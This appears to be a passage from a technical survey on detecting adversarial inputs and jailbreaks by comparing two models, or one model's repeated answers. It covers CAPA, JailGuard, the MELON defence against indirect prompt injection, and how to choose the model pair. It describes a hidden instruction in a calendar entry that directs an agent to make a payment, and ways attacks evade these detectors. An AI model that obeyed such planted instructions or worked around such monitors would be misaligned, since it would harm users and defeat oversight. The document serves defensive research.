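The first line multiplies confidence scores the same way as the training loss Bagnall and colleagues used to make image classifiers disagree. The second line gives the agreement expected from two independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such a pair, 1 for models that always agree with full confidence, and negative for models that agree less than expected by chance.

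If only the chosen answers are known, each chosen option gets a confidence of 1. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.653. The table shows four ways their answers could overlap, and what a detector comparing them would catch.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | CAPA | Primary model's 20 errors exposed | False alarms on its 80 right answers |
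|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 18.7 | 16 |
| Related, but wrong answers differ | 70 | 0 | 10 | 0.13 | 20 | 10 |
| Related, and most wrong answers match | 70 | 6 | 4 | 0.31 | 14 | 10 |
| Identical | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the models agree on 76 questions, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31. An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it gives the second and third pairs the same score, 0.375. CAPA gives these two pairs different scores, and a detector would also distinguish them.

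However, the pair with the lowest CAPA is not always the best check. The second pair has a higher CAPA than the independent pair but exposes more errors and raises fewer false alarms, because its models tend to be right on the same questions and give different answers when both are wrong. An operator should look separately at how often wrong answers match and how often the models disagree on questions that the primary model answers correctly.

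Using the confidence scores also makes CAPA less sensitive to near ties. If one model gives two options 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers differ even though their scores are nearly identical. The observed agreement on that question is 0.50. It is almost the same, 0.51, for two models that choose the same option when one gives the options 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

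### Why language models share errors

Common ancestry is one cause of shared errors, as it is for speech recognisers. On the Stanford leaderboard, two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to build on the other's language model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But ancestry can be hard to see from outside, so buying from two companies doesn't guarantee two different models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

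Kim and colleagues used regression to separate the factors that affect how often two models' wrong answers match. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer added 6.6. On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered much more. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13.5 points more often than those of two average models.

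Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, might not add enough diversity. Both studies predate the strongest current models, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

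Choosing an auxiliary model is difficult because a stronger one raises fewer false alarms but is more likely to repeat the primary model's mistakes.

Shared training data is a plausible cause too, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but its effect is harder to isolate. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, changing the data recipe made little difference to which jailbreaks worked. But the recipes may have had a lot in common, and the tests concerned refusals rather than knowledge.

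Shared errors can still be a problem when the second model judges the first model's answer instead of answering the question itself. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the official answers. The judges gave higher marks to models with errors similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

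### Measuring closeness from ordinary answers

CAPA requires multiple-choice questions or something similar, and Goel and colleagues leave free text to later work. Helm and colleagues measured similarity in free text by comparing what models write in response to the same prompts. They converted each answer to an embedding and computed the distance between models *i* and *j* as

distance = √(average over prompts of ‖*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*‖²)

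where *μᵢ* and *μⱼ* are the models' average embeddings for a prompt. They then placed each model in an eight-dimensional space that preserved these distances as well as possible.

The study covered 82 models from 24 providers. Models close together in this space tended to be about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks, so an operator could estimate a new model's vulnerability from its neighbours'. Harmless prompts measured closeness about as well as typical harmful ones, so an operator could compare two models' general behaviour without sending attacks to either.

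With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.25. This headline result is harder to credit to closeness, because this version of the method also counted how many of the 50 attacks succeeded on the new model and gave that count an average weight of 84%. Closeness alone scored 0.87. It was more useful with only five prompts, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.59 for the count alone.

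Closeness also predicted how well a defence would transfer. Helm and colleagues chose an example refusal that protected one model when placed before each prompt, then tried it on other models. A defence from the closest model lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from a random model by the same provider. With a language model as the judge, the gap was smaller, at 22.1 points versus 21.2. The defences also made the models they were designed for refuse more harmless prompts, cutting compliance from 73% to 41%.

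Helm and colleagues did not test pairs of models as detectors, but their results suggest that an operator should measure how differently two models behave rather than rely on the providers' names, and should be wary of a very close pair. Similar models made the best pairs in driving perception, but if two chatbots both comply with the same jailbreak, comparing whether they complied shows no disagreement and the failure goes unnoticed. Closeness is also an imperfect guide to shared failures, because two models may each comply with 30% of jailbreaks but not the same ones.

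### Several answers from one model

An operator with only one language model can compare its answers to slightly altered copies of a prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, developed a detector that does this. The idea is that many hostile prompts depend on a carefully built text and stop working when it is disturbed, while an ordinary question keeps its meaning. The detector works as follows:

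1. Make several altered copies of the prompt, eight by default. Some have added punctuation, some are translated into another language and back, and some have random insertions, mostly in the sentences with the most frequently repeated words.
2. Get the model's answer to each copy, and flag the prompt immediately if every answer is a refusal.
3. Convert the answers to embeddings and compute *Sᵢₖ*, the cosine between answers *i* and *k*.
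4. Scale each answer's similarities so that they add up to 1, which gives *Qᵢ*(*k*) = *Sᵢₖ* / Σ *Sᵢₘ*, summed over all answers *m*.
5. For each pair of answers, compute the disagreement score

   *Dᵢⱼ* = Σ *Qᵢ*(*k*) ln(*Qᵢ*(*k*)/*Qⱼ*(*k*)), summed over all answers *k*

6. Raise an alarm if any of these scores reaches the threshold, which was 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5.

Suppose three answers have a cosine similarity of 0.9 for every pair. The scaled similarities are then nearly the same for each answer, and the highest score for any pair is 0.004, so the prompt passes. If the third answer is instead a refusal with a cosine of 0.3 to the other two, the scaled similarities are 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 for the first answer and 0.19, 0.19 and 0.63 for the third. The score for the first and third answers is 0.51, far above the threshold.

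Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 4,000 text attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 or a similar system, and on 6,000 ordinary prompts. It was right 86.14% of the time, at least 11.8 percentage points better than the other methods they compared. Labelling every prompt as harmless would have been right 60% of the time. They reported accuracy on ordinary prompts only as above 80%, so the false-positive rate could be nearly 20%, which would be impractical for a public chatbot. Using four copies instead of eight lowered accuracy only slightly, but still required four extra answers per prompt.

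Zhang and colleagues warn that the settings depend on the model and that the detector may miss new kinds of attack. A persuasive request in plain language may still work after small changes to its wording, just as an ordinary question does.

A still simpler approach is to send the same prompt several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Luo and Gowda found that taking more answers revealed additional harmful ones, with most of the increase coming by about the third answer.

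This is useful for finding out whether a model can be made to misbehave, but less useful for detecting an attack from inconsistent answers. Suppose the system generates one answer to show the user and two more for comparison. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and the answer to be shown is harmful, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two is a refusal (1 − 0.1²). If the jailbreak works 95% of the time, the chance is only about 10%, so the comparison works worst against the most reliable jailbreaks.

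The inconsistency detector that Luo and Gowda tested caught more harmful answers than a word-based detector, but it raised many false alarms because harmless answers also vary. The evidence is thin because they used four small models and simple automatic labels, and in one analysis, one model produced only 16 successful jailbreaks and another produced 4.

### Re-running an agent without the user's task

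Comparison is easier when the model takes actions. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read email or make payments. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects this by running the agent a second time without the user's task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material it read. Agreement therefore suggests an attack, as it does with the backdoor expert in image classification.

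At each step, the detector does the following:

1. Let the agent choose its next tool call as usual, but don't carry it out yet.
2. Start a second run with the same retrieved material but without the user's task or the agent's earlier actions. A neutral request takes their place, such as to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. Save all tool calls from the second run, since the agent may follow a hidden instruction earlier there than in the original run.
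4. Convert the tool calls to short descriptions and compare their embeddings. If the original call has a cosine above 0.8 with any saved call, stop the agent.

Suppose a user asks for the time of their next meeting, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The detector stops the agent if it tries to make the payment in both runs. If the agent ignores the instruction and looks up the meeting, its actions differ between the runs, so the detector lets it continue.

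Zhu and colleagues tested this with four styles of attack on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
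| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

The detector's performance depended much more on what it compared than on the threshold. When Zhu and colleagues compared the whole response, including the text around the tool call, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs took the same harmful action but described it differently. Varying the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 kept the success rate at about 1%.

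The detector roughly doubled the number of model calls. With GPT-4o, it also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks rather than mistakes, but an operator whose users often make such requests would need another way to allow them. GPT-4o completed 12 fewer tasks with the detector than without it, so the nine alarms don't account for the whole loss.

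Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past the detector. In 48 of them, the attack succeeded through the text of the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. The detector compares only tool calls, so it could not catch these. In most of the others, the agent made different tool calls in the two runs because the original run already had some of the information the attack needed.

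They also propose using *n* different neutral requests and averaging the similarities, and give a mathematical limit on the error rate. If the average similarity is expected to be *μ* and the threshold is *θ*, the probability of an error is at most

exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²)

With 100 requests, a threshold of 0.5, and expected similarities of 0.3 for ordinary actions and 0.7 for attacks, the formula gives about 0.03% (Zhu and colleagues give 0.018%). But it assumes that the results of the 100 runs are independent, the same assumption that failed for separately written software. All the runs use the same model and retrieved material, so if one run misses a hidden instruction, many others may miss it too.

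The attacks in these tests followed fixed patterns, and none was designed to evade the comparison. The low success rates therefore measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

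## How to choose the pair

Close relatives of the primary model made the best auxiliary models in driving perception and the early speech tests, but a very different model did best in image classification. Operators therefore have to measure the candidates and can't choose a pair just by how similar the models look. Several common measures of diversity were designed for a different purpose, to predict how accurate a group's combined answer would be.

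### Four measures from one table

Run both models on *n* ordinary inputs with known answers and count four outcomes:

| | Auxiliary model right | Auxiliary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model right | *a* | *b* |
| Primary model wrong | *c* | *d* |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, define three useful measures from these counts:

- The disagreement rate, (*b* + *c*)/*n*, is the share of inputs on which exactly one model is right.
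- The double-fault rate, *d*/*n*, is the share on which both are wrong.
- The Q statistic, (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*), is 0 if the models err independently, positive if they tend to err on the same inputs and negative if they tend to err on different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a fourth measure, error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people who rate the same items, to the models' errors. If the models' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

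observed overlap = (*a* + *d*)/*n*

chance overlap = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap)/(1 − chance overlap)

The made-up example below compares three auxiliary models for a primary model that is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. The last column is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the share of the primary model's right answers that the auxiliary model contradicts.

| Auxiliary model | *a* / *b* / *c* / *d* | Disagreement | Double fault | Q | κ | Right answers contradicted |
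|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, related errors | 860 / 40 / 40 / 60 | 8% | 6% | 0.94 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 810 / 90 / 90 / 10 | 18% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 630 / 270 / 70 / 30 | 34% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 30% |

Q and κ are the same for both independent models, although the weaker one contradicts three times as many of the primary model's right answers and exposes only 70 of its mistakes, compared with 90 for the stronger one. A designer who looked only for the highest disagreement rate would choose the weakest model.

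A low κ can also come from a gap in accuracy. Two models that are 90% and 70% accurate can't have a κ above 0.41, even if the weaker one makes every mistake the stronger one makes. Geirhos and colleagues note that the test inputs should be hard enough for both models to make errors. On 1,000 inputs, two models that are 99% accurate make about ten mistakes each, too few to measure how often their mistakes coincide.

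None of the four measures records which wrong answer a model gave. When both models are wrong, their labels may still differ, so the related pair above would conflict on between 8% and 14% of ordinary inputs. CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure from the section on language models, takes the labels into account.

### What these measures predict

Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten diversity measures with the accuracy of groups of classifiers and concluded that the results "raise some doubts" about using such measures to build ensembles. In one simple example they give, two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. One of the measures, based on how evenly the votes split, gives this group the highest possible diversity. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, but the measured diversity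 stays the same.

Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten diversity measures against ten ways of combining three classifiers, on two datasets. Only two measures, the double-fault rate and difficulty, correlated reasonably well with accuracy, and only for two of the combination methods. Difficulty is the variance of the share of classifiers that get each input right. It is high when the classifiers all fail on the same inputs, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Neither result surprised Shipp and Kuncheva, because both measures are indirectly related to the group's accuracy.

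These studies used ordinary inputs, so they don't show how well any of the measures predicts attack detection. For a detector, the disagreement rate is mainly useful for estimating false alarms. When only one model is right about an input, an ensemble has a chance to correct the mistake, but a detector raises an alarm, which is usually false if the primary model was right.

### Measures that need attacks or access to the models

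To estimate detection, a designer has to attack the primary model and run the successful attacks through the auxiliary model. If the detector compares labels, then

detection rate = 1 − rate of shared wrong answers

where both rates are shares of the attacks that fooled the primary model. The transfer rate also counts attacks that give the two models different wrong labels, so it sets only a lower limit:

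detection rate ≥ 1 − transfer rate

Both rates depend on the attack as well as the pair. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) attacked one image classifier and tested the altered images on 1,024 others that differed only in their random starting weights. The other networks averaged 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but 62% on images altered in one step along the attacked network's gradient, 41% after ten small steps, and 6% after an attack set to produce a very confident wrong answer. Comparing labels with one of these networks would catch at least about 41% of the ten-step attacks, but might catch only about 6% of the confident ones.

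Gradient similarity can also help narrow down a long list of candidates. Measuring it requires both models' weights but no finished attacks. However, as explained in the theory section, the gradients can align in some places even when their average similarity on ordinary inputs is low.

Representation similarity measures how much the models' internal signals have in common. One way to measure it is to test how well a simple formula translates one model's embeddings into the other's. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) instead pooled the internal features of two image classifiers, ranked them by how much they differed, and counted how many were needed to classify ImageNet photographs with 76% accuracy. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights needed 2,304 features, while two trained on different data needed 512, because the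 second pair's features overlapped less. This test also used ordinary photographs, so it can't replace a count of shared wrong answers.

### The floor on false alarms

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks with the same test error ε usually disagree on a fraction of ordinary inputs close to ε. In principle, that fraction could range from 0, if the networks made identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never erred on the same input. The team trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on three datasets of small images. When the two networks learned from separate halves of the data, they typically disagreed on 1 to 1.1 times as many images as one network got wrong. When they learned from the same data and differed only in starting weights or the order of the images, the ratio was between about 0.8 and 1.

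Two such networks with 95% accuracy would therefore disagree on roughly 5% of ordinary inputs. They would also share many mistakes, because when the disagreement rate equals each network's error rate, at least half of each network's mistakes must be on inputs that the other also gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues explain the equality through calibration, which means a stated probability matches how often the prediction is right. Suppose, for a large group of images, 70% of training runs would label each image "cat" and 30% "dog". Two random runs disagree 42% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²). If the runs are calibrated as a group, 70% of these images are cats and 30% are dogs, so a random run is also wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

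The explanation is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels. So an operator should not use disagreement to estimate a model's error rate on unusual traffic. The operator can still measure the false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on calibration, by running both models on ordinary unlabeled traffic and counting the conflicts.

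A detector can raise fewer alarms than this floor by ignoring conflicts in which either model has low confidence, but it will then miss attacks that produce such conflicts.

### A million inputs and 100 attacks

Suppose model A receives a million inputs, including 100 attacks that all fool it. An operator can check A's answers against one of two auxiliary models, B or C. Model B disagrees with A on 2% of ordinary inputs and gives the same wrong answer as A on 30% of the attacks. Model C disagrees with A on 8% of ordinary inputs but gives the same wrong answer on only 5% of the attacks.

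| | Auxiliary model B | Auxiliary model C |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 70 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 19,998 | 79,992 |
| False alarms per attack caught | 286 | 842 |

C catches 25 more attacks and raises 59,994 more false alarms, or about 2,400 for each extra attack caught. It is worth choosing only if missing an attack is worse than handling 2,400 false alarms. A bank checking large payments might accept that many, but a photo-sharing service probably wouldn't.

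The answer also depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, *f* each detector's false-positive rate and *d* its detection rate. Then

extra false alarms per extra attack caught = (*f*(C) − *f*(B))(1 − π) / ((*d*(C) − *d*(B))π)

If 1% of inputs are attacks instead of 0.01%, the figure drops from 2,400 to about 24. Operators rarely know this share, π, in advance, so they should try several plausible values.

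The table compares the two models at different false-positive rates, so it doesn't show which is the better check. If both models give confidence scores, the operator can raise C's threshold until it also flags only 2% of ordinary inputs. C is better at that rate if it still catches more than 70 attacks.

### What makes two models err differently

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50. To keep differences in skill from affecting the result, they mostly used models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. For each pair, they counted the photographs that exactly one model got right. The count rose as the training methods diverged, in this order:

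1. different random starting weights
2. different training settings, such as the learning rate
3. different architecture
4. different learning objective
5. different training data

The effects of the training objective and the training data are hard to separate. Only two models changed the objective alone, and the models that differed most from the ResNet-50 had usually changed both. For example, CLIP, which was trained on a separate collection of images and text, did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature.

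A second model that differs only in architecture may add little. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Regardless of architecture, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work that found surprisingly similar errors in networks trained with and without labels, so changing the training objective doesn't guarantee different errors either. On two of the three kinds of image, the networks' errors coincided with people's hardly more often than expected by chance. A person who reviews alarms may therefore be a more independent check than another convolutional network.

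Differences between models that make an ensemble more accurate can also make a detector raise more false alarms. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained model with 75.5%, and the ensemble reached 83.4%. If the ensemble is right only when at least one model is, both models were wrong on at most 16.6% of the photographs. Exactly one was therefore wrong on at least 14.8%, so a detector that compared their labels would flag at least that share of ordinary photographs.

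The order may also change under attack, since Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested only unaltered images. Some later results fit the order. For example, attacks had little success when transferred between image networks with different learning objectives. But among the small language models that Chang and colleagues tested, changing the pretraining data reduced the overlap in jailbreaks barely more than repeating the pretraining with a new seed did. Speech recognisers with different self-supervised objectives also still shared weaknesses. The order is a reasonable guide to which candidates to try, but the operator still has to test them with attacks.

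### A second model or a second look

An operator could also run the primary model again on slightly altered copies of the input. This requires no other model, so a second model should be added only if it is shown to detect manipulated inputs better.

Steinberg and Munro tested what extra models contribute while keeping the number of detectors fixed. Each detector is a small network that decides whether an image has been attacked by reading the 512 numbers in an image classifier's second-to-last layer, rather than by comparing classifiers' answers. The researchers averaged ten detectors that each read a different classifier, and compared this with the average of ten that all read the same one. The table gives accuracy on a test set that was half ordinary images and half attacked ones.

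| Attack used in training and testing | One detector, one classifier | Ten detectors, one classifier | Ten detectors, ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 81.9% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Ten small steps | 78.8% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Confident wrong answer | 87.0% | 88.3% | 93.7% |

Adding detectors raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and having them read different classifiers added another five or six. The gain was less reliable on attacks the detectors had not trained on. Detectors trained on the confident attack were about 60% accurate on the one-step attack, whether they read one classifier or ten.

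This is good evidence that several models contain more useful information than one, even when they differ only in their starting weights. But the detectors didn't read the attacked network, so the test compared ten auxiliary models with one. It didn't test whether adding a second model works better than having the first process the input again. The attacker also didn't know about the detector.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared a model's predictions on each image before and after mild changes. They used six changes: a two-degree rotation, a little noise, a little blur, JPEG compression, slightly higher brightness, and slightly higher contrast. Their consistency score is high if the label stays the same and the confidence hardly changes.

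For finding ordinary mistakes, the score was worse than simply reading the model's confidence on the original image. Across 16 combinations of network and image collection, it had an average AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh's explanation starts with the margin, the gap between the model's two highest raw scores. If a change moves the list of raw scores by a distance *m*, the label can change only if

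margin ≤ √2 × *m*

Labels change on images with small margins, and the margin can be calculated from the model's original output. Among images with similar margins, scores moved by almost the same amount whether the prediction was right or wrong.

A second look also raises some false alarms even when no input has been manipulated. JPEG compression alone changed the label of 21.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs in one group of networks, and 5.1% or fewer in the other three.

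An attack can make the original confidence misleading, and then the second look does add information. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks without trying to evade the detector, and measured these AUCs:

| Largest change to a pixel | Low confidence as the warning sign | Low consistency | Movement of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
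| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

The last column measures how far the same six changes move the network's internal signals, and this measure worked best at 2/255 and 4/255. The AUC of 0.023 for confidence means that attacked images almost always had higher confidence than ordinary ones. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would therefore have an AUC of 0.977 against this attack, better than either kind of second look. An attacker could probably avoid that detector easily by aiming for ordinary confidence.

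Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who tried to keep the wrong answer stable under the six changes. When the attack gave stability a lot of weight, it escaped the detector completely but fooled the classifier only 6% to 9% of the time. They conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model while keeping the wrong answer stable. But a more moderate attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, still fooled the classifier 86% of the time and lowered the detector's AUC from 0.76 to 0.67. They did not test stronger versions.

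Han and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. In their test, using a second model detected attacks better than rerunning the first model on a simplified image, but the second model was also more accurate than the first. A fair test would give both methods the same computing time and would also try using that time for a better primary model.

A lightweight substitute for a second model is unlikely to be enough. Kalita and Singh trained five final layers on the same frozen network and combined their outputs. The combination was barely better at finding ordinary mistakes than one final layer, with an AUC of 0.854 compared with 0.851. All five layers received the same internal signals, which left little room for their outputs to differ.

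### A selection procedure

An operator can use these measurements in the following order.

1. **Set the alarm budget.** Decide how many false alarms people or fallback systems can handle each day, and divide by the daily number of inputs to get the highest acceptable false-positive rate. List the wrong outputs that would do the most harm, such as a missed pedestrian or an unauthorised payment.
2. **List candidates.** Include a close relative of the primary model, a model with a different objective and different data, and a second look by the primary model. Record which candidates share pretrained weights or training data with the primary model or with popular public models.
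3. **Measure conflicts on ordinary traffic.** Set each candidate's threshold to the same false-positive rate, and drop candidates that can detect little at that rate. The sample has to be large. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 inputs contains about one false alarm, while 100,000 contain about 100.
4. **Attack the primary model alone.** Use several kinds of attack, including ones that aim for the harmful outputs from step 1, and count the successful attacks that raise no alarm. Add transfer attacks computed on public models. If 300 representative attacks all raise an alarm, the true miss rate could still be about 1% (3/300, a standard statistical limit at 95% confidence).
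5. **Attack both models together.** Give the tester both models, the disagreement score and the threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues call this a "perfect knowledge" attacker. Report the share of all attempts that produce a harmful output without an alarm, for several sizes of change. If this attacker does worse than the one in step 4, the test is faulty.
6. **Compare what is left with the alternatives.** Check whether a second look, or a better primary model with no detector, would prevent as much harm for the same cost.
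7. **Repeat the tests after every change.** A new version of either model can change both the false alarms and the shared wrong answers.

Step 5 may reverse the ranking from step 4, especially if one candidate is closely related to the primary model. An operator who can't keep the auxiliary model secret should give more weight to step 5.

Inputs that get the same wrong answer from both models in steps 4 and 5 are worth saving for later tests. *TWINFUZZ*, by Dai, Mo and colleagues, collects similar inputs to generate new training examples. It runs altered images through an adversarially trained model and a weaker one, and keeps those on which the two agree. It doesn't check the correct labels, so both models may be right about some of the images, and an operator building a test set would have to remove those.

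If the primary model takes 10 milliseconds per input and the auxiliary model takes 30, running both uses four times as much computing time as running the primary model alone. The answer arrives after 40 milliseconds if they run one after the other, or 30 if they run in parallel on separate hardware. A service that labels photographs can publish the primary model's answer immediately and correct it later, but a self-driving car has to wait for the check or act without it. Running the auxiliary model only on suspicious inputs saves time but makes evasion easier, as in the malware system with two thresholds.

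Reviewing false alarms can take far more time than running the auxiliary model. A model that takes 30 milliseconds per input needs about eight hours of processor time for a million inputs. If it raises 20,000 false alarms and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 167 hours.
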